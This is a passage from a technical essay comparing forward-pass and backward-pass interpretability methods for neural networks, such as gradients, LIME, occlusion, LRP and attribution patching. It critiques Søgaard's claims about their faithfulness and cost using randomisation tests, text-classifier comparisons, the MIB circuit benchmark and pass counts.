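The functions f and g are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires any such method to give x a score of 1 for both functions at x = 2. But their derivatives near x = 2 are ½ and −1, so raising x raises f and lowers g. With more inputs, linearity lets one build similar pairs by adding functions.

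"Random guessing" here is a worst-case standard. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's conclusion as a statistical test and ask whether that test is reliable for every model in the class. The theorem might not apply to a network with additional known structure, and it does not apply to a linear model. They also show average-case failures for random polynomials and on eight datasets.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, which Bilodeau and colleagues describe as approximations close to the input. Each of Søgaard's two sides therefore includes both covered and uncovered methods. Bilodeau and colleagues' description of LIME fits C-LIME with small noise better than the usual version of LIME, which switches features to a baseline. The usual version also gives x a coefficient of 1 for both f and g. So does occlusion, which the theorem doesn't cover because its scores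 needn't add up to the change in output.

Methods outside the theorem also have limits. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that if the model could be any polynomial, its value and gradient at one input reveal nothing about how it classifies any finite set of other inputs, because for every possible set of answers, some polynomial with that value and gradient produces them. A gradient becomes informative when the model's gradients are bounded and change smoothly. For example, if a function's slope is 3 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, a step of length λ raises its value by at least 3λ − λ², so any step shorter than 3 must increase it. This guarantee doesn't hold for a ReLU network, because its slope can jump at a gate.

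### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what "equivalent" means. If it means equal scores on every network, observation 3.5 is false, and a forward-mode derivative is a counterexample. If it means identical steps, the observation is true, but this definition also rules out the equivalences within cells that Søgaard wants researchers to look for.

How much the methods differ on networks that people use remains an empirical question. A fair test would run forward and backward methods on the same network and inputs, with matching baselines and noise, and convert all the scores to the same scale. If direction affects what a method computes, explanations from methods that run in the same direction should then be closer to each other than to those from methods that run in the opposite direction. The comparison by Han and colleagues found the opposite, but it didn't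 put weights and contributions on a common scale, and it used networks with at most 24 input features. Repeating it on large language models, with the scales matched, would provide much stronger evidence.

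## Whether the kind of method predicts its faithfulness or cost

According to Søgaard's observations 3.2 and 3.3, a local method can't be unfaithful, and a global method can at best be approximately faithful. If so, faithfulness would depend on whether a method fits parameters to a sample, not on the direction of the pass. Direction seems a better guide to how much computation a method needs, because one backward pass can score every input at once, but both generalisations have large exceptions.

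### Two meanings of "faithful"

Søgaard calls a method faithful if whatever it fits matches its target with zero loss. On this view, the scores of a method that fits nothing are never unfaithful, though people can misinterpret them.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the word differently. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Since nobody can inspect that process directly, researchers test for it indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests:

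- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

Søgaard's definition matches one test based on the first assumption. The test applies when the explanation is itself a model, and it measures *fidelity*, or how closely the explanation's decisions match those of the original model. A loss of zero means perfect fidelity. A gradient or a heat map doesn't make decisions, so the test doesn't apply to it, and Søgaard counts it as faithful by default.

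This default is too permissive. A method could run the small network once and give half of the output score to each input. At (4, 1), where the output is 11, it would return (5.5, 5.5), although raising x₂ lowers the output. The method fits no parameters, so it can't be unfaithful in Søgaard's sense. In Jacovi and Goldberg's sense it is a very poor explanation, because it splits the score equally regardless of how the network uses each input.

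Søgaard's definition can also favour the less accurate of two real methods. The earlier LIME fit to the small network at (2, 1) had coefficients of 4 and −2, and its mean squared error over the four runs, with the weights used in that fit, is about 0.44. The occlusion scores, (3, −3), involve no fitting, so they have no error by this definition. But they can also be used to predict the same four runs, by subtracting the score of each removed input from 3. The predictions are correct when one input is missing, but when both are missing the prediction is 3 − 3 + 3 = 3 and the network returns 0. With the same weights, the mean squared error of these predictions is 1.

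Søgaard could reply that this misinterprets the occlusion scores, but he would then have to specify what they mean, and one could test whether they are accurate in that sense. Occlusion scores give the exact effect of removing one input at a time, but they are inaccurate when read as contributions that one can add up.

Observation 3.3 is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. They argue that every explanation loses some information about the model, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Søgaard's ε is such a measure, but he applies it only to global methods.

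Even for those, a low ε isn't enough. The retrained pruned network from an earlier section matched the original perfectly on two inputs but used one hidden unit instead of two.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against asking people whether an explanation looks right, because that measures its *plausibility*, or how convincing it is. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlighting shows them when to trust the model, even though it doesn't explain the model's predictions.

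### Scrambling the weights

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that needs no human judgement. If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones. Löffler and colleagues use a version that randomises one layer after another, from the output to the input. After each step they compare the new map with the original using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two patterns are. The network's accuracy falls towards the level of guessing, so a map that stays the same can't be explaining how the trained network reached its answers.

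Some backward methods produced explanations that barely changed in the test by Adebayo and colleagues. The small network shows how this can happen with guided backpropagation. In the earlier example with a second output weight of −2, guided backpropagation discarded the negative signal and returned (3, −3) at (4, 1). Changing that weight to −20 lowers the output from 7 to −11 and changes the gradient from (1, −5) to (−17, −23), but guided backpropagation still returns (3, −3).

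Sixt and colleagues (2020) gave a mathematical reason for such failures. It is easiest to see with a rule that passes down only positive shares, like the version of LRP that ignores negative contributions. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other one. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, the shares are as follows:

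| Layers passed | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.504 | 0.496 |

If all the relevance starts at the second unit, the two columns swap, and after three layers the shares are 0.496 and 0.504. The scores at the bottom are therefore almost the same whichever upper unit the relevance starts at. Scrambling the upper layers changes that starting point but has little effect on the final map.

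Derivatives can be negative, so they don't have to converge in this way. For example, if every layer has the weights (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) and all gates are open, the signals that start at the two units stay at right angles to each other through any number of layers.

The randomisation test thus separates some backward methods from others, and the rule applied at each layer matters more than the direction of the pass. The test also undermines observation 3.2, because guided backpropagation is a local method. Occlusion and LIME compute their scores from the network's outputs, so the scores will generally change when scrambling the network changes those outputs.

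Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because its map would change whenever the weights did, but the map would explain nothing. Löffler and colleagues also cite Yona and Greenfeld (2021), who showed that the results depend on the distribution of the data, so the test alone can't rank methods. Löffler and colleagues still used it as one of six measures, which included robustness to small changes in the input. The measures were largely uncorrelated, and none of the nine methods was consistently best on all of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also warns against treating faithfulness, stability and randomisation tests as measures of the same thing.

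### Removing inputs, with and without retraining

Another test removes the inputs with the highest scores and measures how much the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg call this *erasure*. It measures the network's behaviour directly, but like occlusion it can produce unnatural inputs, such as a review with half its words missing.

The way a test removes inputs can also favour certain explanations. Löffler and colleagues describe one version for time series that replaces the individual time points with the highest scores, and another that replaces a connected stretch around the highest-scoring point. The second suits methods that highlight connected stretches, but it can misjudge a method that correctly picks out two distant points.

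Removal-and-retraining tests (Hooker and colleagues, 2019) deal with the unnatural inputs by training a new network on the altered data. The new network has learned from inputs with missing parts, so a fall in accuracy is better evidence that those parts held useful information. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) list the work by Hooker and colleagues among several critiques of the faithfulness of importance scores, and report that this faithfulness depends on both the task and the model.

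Retraining creates a different problem. Suppose x₂ is always a copy of x₁ and the original network uses only x₁. A faithful explanation gives x₁ all the credit. But if researchers remove x₁ and retrain, the new network can use x₂ instead without losing accuracy, so the correct explanation appears to have failed. The test measures which inputs contain information that no other input supplies, and these may not be the inputs the original network used.

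### Both kinds of method on text classifiers

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) compared forward-pass and backward-pass methods using tests that did not alter the input's words. For the first test, they joined ten random sentences from different newsgroup posts and had a network assign the combined text to one of 20 topics. An explanation scored a hit if its highest-ranked word came from a post on the predicted topic.

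In the second test, a network read the start of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. An explanation scored a hit if it ranked the verb's subject highest, such as "link" in "the link provided by the editor above".

The table gives results for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. It omits some versions of methods that Poerner and colleagues tested. *LIMSSE*, their variant of LIME, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on 3,000 short pieces of the text. *Cell decomposition* divides the score between words using the values of the network's gates.

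| Method | Side | Topic hits (%) | Subject hits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (length) | Backward | 25 | 63 |
| Gradient times input | Backward | 59 | 73 |
| Integrated gradients | Backward | 60 | 78 |
| DeepLIFT | Backward | 78 | 85 |
| LRP | Backward | 79 | 86 |
| Deleting one word | Forward | 54 | 79 |
| Occluding one word | Forward | 60 | 86 |
| Cell decomposition | Forward | 77 | 86 |
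| LIMSSE, from labels only | Forward | 78 | 44 |
| LIMSSE, from class scores | Forward | 83 | 67 |
| Random word | — | 22 | 27 |

Scores vary much more within each kind of method than between the two kinds. On topics, the backward methods score from 25% to 79% and the forward methods from 54% to 83%, and the forward methods in the table are about 10 points better on average. On subjects, the backward methods are about 5 points better on average, and the best method of each kind scores 86%.

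Other differences explain the results better. LIMSSE uses pieces of at most six words, so it can't detect a dependency between a verb and a subject too far apart to fit in one piece. The length of a gradient doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. The kind of network also matters. On topics, the plain gradient scored 25% with the LSTM but 79% with a convolutional network.

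These tests don't measure faithfulness perfectly either. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb is plural, but an explanation that highlights it gets no credit. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-supplied labels because they reflect what a model should use rather than what it does use. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute scores are unreliable but defend the comparison between methods. Because every method is scored against the same flawed labels, the large differences between methods of the same kind are still informative.

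### A benchmark for language models

The most direct recent comparison is in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). One part compares methods for finding circuits in GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are completing sentences about who gave something to whom, adding and subtracting, and answering multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions at two levels of difficulty.

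To evaluate a circuit, the benchmark keeps its connections as they are and replaces the activations carried by all the others with values from a different input. Let m be the difference between the model's scores for the correct answer and for the answer that fits the other input. The faithfulness of a circuit C from a network N is

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where ∅ is the empty circuit, with every connection replaced. For example, if m is 5 for the full network, 1 for the empty circuit and 4 for the chosen circuit, then f = 3/4.

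Each method ranks the connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of different sizes from the ranking. *Circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the average distance between f and 1 over these sizes, so 0 is best. *Circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the average of f, and higher is better. CPR can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer. CMD counts any difference from 1 as an error, so it is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by faithfulness.

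The table below gives CMD scores for the three combinations of model and task on which Mueller and colleagues could run exact activation patching. The last column gives the average over all 11 combinations for methods that were run on every one.

| Method | Side | Giving, GPT-2 | Giving, Qwen | Colours, Qwen | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of connections | Forward | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | — |
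| Information flow routes | Forward | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Attribution patching of connections | Backward | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Same, integrated gradients on inputs | Backward | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Same, integrated gradients on activations | Backward | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Attribution patching of neurons | Backward | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Learned mask | Backward | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | — |
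| Random ranking | — | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

*Information flow routes* keeps a connection if the output of one component is similar to the input of the next. It reads activations without changing them. The learned mask uses gradients to find a small set of connections that preserves the model's behaviour.

On GPT-2, the best forward and backward scores differ by only 0.01, while scores within each group differ by 0.35 or more. On both Qwen tasks, however, every backward method beats every forward one. The best forward and backward scores differ by 0.48 on one task and 0.31 on the other, more than the spread within either group.

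That gap is hard to attribute to the backward pass. Attribution patching only estimates what exact patching measures, so its higher scores can't come from measuring the effect of a single connection more accurately. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it takes so long, which may have lowered its scores. They also point out that exact patching tests one connection at a time, while a circuit depends on many connections together. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) likewise notes that low error on individual effects doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit.

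In all three cases, CPR scores vary more within each kind of method than between the best forward method and the best backward method. Exact patching scores higher than integrated gradients on inputs on GPT-2, 2.30 to 1.85, but lower on Qwen's sentence task, 1.21 to 1.63. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, where AUROC measures how well a method distinguishes the circuit's connections from the others. Forward methods score from 0.28 to 0.71 and backward methods from 0.30 to 0.81.

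Overall, Mueller and colleagues place integrated gradients on inputs first on both measures, and find ordinary attribution patching, integrated gradients on activations and the learned mask competitive. Results also depend heavily on whether a method ranks connections or neurons. Attribution patching has an average CMD of 0.08 for connections and 0.39 for neurons, even though both versions use gradients. Small circuits are difficult to build from neurons because including a neuron brings in part of every connection leaving its component.

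#### Later results

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report other teams' results on the benchmark's private test data. One team averaged the rankings from three versions of attribution patching and a learned mask. Its CPR scores were 2.43 for GPT-2 and 1.88 for Qwen on the sentence task, and 1.19 for Qwen on the colour questions. All three were higher than the scores of exact patching or any single gradient method in the original benchmark.

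Another team kept the integrated-gradients scores but chose connections differently. It repeatedly resampled the data to remove connections whose scores were positive on some examples and negative on others. This raised CPR from 2.08 to 2.39 on Llama's sentence task, but on Llama's colour questions the method's CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for ordinary integrated gradients on inputs.

A third team intervened on whole paths from the input to the output. This forward method did very well on GPT-2's sentence task, with a CMD of 0.02, but poorly on Qwen's, with 0.57. Forward interventions can therefore match the best gradient methods on one model and fall far behind on another. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the measure.

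*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still lists integrated gradients on inputs as the best method on average in the original benchmark, and cites evidence that gradient-based scores vary widely between inputs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version of the method that scores connections by their effect on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Researchers often judge circuits by KL divergence too, so this version has an advantage in those tests, as some heat maps do in removal tests.

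#### Fitted and unfitted methods

A second part of the benchmark tests observations 3.2 and 3.3 more directly. In the colour questions, a model might first find the position of the correct option and then look up its letter. The benchmark measures how well a method finds where the model stores each of these variables. It takes the part of a hidden state that the method proposes, replaces it with its value from another question, and checks whether the answer changes as it should if only that variable had changed.

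*Distributed alignment search* learns which directions in the hidden state to replace. It fits parameters to a sample, so it is global in Søgaard's sense. The simplest alternative replaces the whole hidden state and fits nothing. Averaged over layers, Gemma gave the expected answer this often:

| Method | Letter (%) | Position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 95 | 77 |
| Whole hidden state | 61 | 44 |

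Søgaard's definition allows the learned directions to be unfaithful, but not the replacement of the whole hidden state, yet the learned directions did much better. In its best layer, replacing the whole hidden state reached 100% for the letter but only 77% for the position, compared with 93% for the learned directions. Replacing the whole state changes both variables at once, so it can't isolate either well. Søgaard could again say that the replacement is exact and only its interpretation is wrong, but the benchmark evaluates the interpretation.

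A very low ε might reflect the flexibility of the method more than the contents of the model. Arad and colleagues describe a team that improved significantly on the learned directions by adding nonlinear functions. In a test of where Llama stores a city's country, for example, the average score rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible functions can find almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't represent, and compare this to probes that memorise their task.

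### Counting the passes

Let N be the number of input features or internal components to score. For one input, the methods need the following passes through the network:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | N + 1 | 0 |
| LIME with S samples | S | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ᴺ | 0 |
| Activation patching | N + 2 | 0 |
| Plain gradient, gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
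| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients with k steps | k | k |

The methods in the table that take the least and the most compute are both forward methods. Among methods that measure an effect on the output, a plain gradient usually takes the least compute, but integrated gradients can take more than occlusion. For a 30-word sentence, occlusion takes 31 forward passes. Integrated gradients takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes with the 50 steps that Poerner and colleagues used, and their LIMSSE takes 3,000 forward passes.

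Covering each part of an image in turn takes more runs when the parts are smaller. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so covering them one at a time takes 50,177 runs, including one on the uncovered image. Covering squares of 16 × 16 pixels takes 197. Integrated gradients takes the same number of passes in either case.

The difference in compute is greatest for connections in language models. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its components, counting the query, key and value inputs of each attention head separately. Patching each connection exactly on 1,000 pairs of inputs would take more than 32 million forward passes, while attribution patching would take 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes. In the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching only on the two smallest models.

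Some backward methods take much longer than others. Mueller and colleagues used five steps for integrated gradients. Interpolating inputs requires those steps only once, but interpolating activations repeats them for every layer, for a total of 60 steps in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that relevance patching avoids the repeated steps.

Researchers can also combine fast estimates with a few exact measurements. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes Guided-AP, which runs exact patching on a few components, uses the results to learn attribution patching's typical errors, and corrects the remaining estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* tests whether reusing errors this way is still worthwhile after counting the compute used for the exact runs, fitting and checking. Arad and colleagues didn't compare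 computing time in their shared task, so its results can't show which method gives the best circuits for a fixed amount of compute.

#### Memory

Storing activations for a backward pass can take much more memory than a forward pass alone. Suppose a model has 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Keeping one hidden state per token for every layer takes about 262 megabytes at two bytes per number. A forward pass that discards each layer's states after using them needs about 8 megabytes for the current ones. In practice, backward passes also store several other values per layer. Software can save memory by discarding some activations and recomputing them later, but this requires extra forward computation.

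Forward methods can also need extra memory. Activation patching, for example, has to store the replacement activations from the other run. Among backward methods, Mueller and colleagues could run attribution patching on all four models, but they didn't have enough memory to run the learned mask on the larger ones.

### What an output-only interface allows

Many commercial models are available only through an interface that accepts an input and returns an output. Occlusion, deletion, LIME and sampled Shapley values all work through such an interface if it returns a score or a probability. If the input is continuous, as with an image, one can also estimate a gradient from finite differences or with C-LIME. This is harder for text because these interfaces normally accept tokens rather than embeddings.

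Fewer methods are usable if the interface returns only the winning label. The black-box version of LIMSSE can still fit a model to the labels, but it loses information about how close each decision was. In the LSTM tests, switching from class scores to labels lowered its hit rate from 83% to 78% on topics and from 67% to 44% on subjects.

The remaining forward-pass and backward-pass methods need access to the network's internals. A service that runs the backward pass for the user would be enough for gradients. Activation patching requires both reading activations and changing them during a run.
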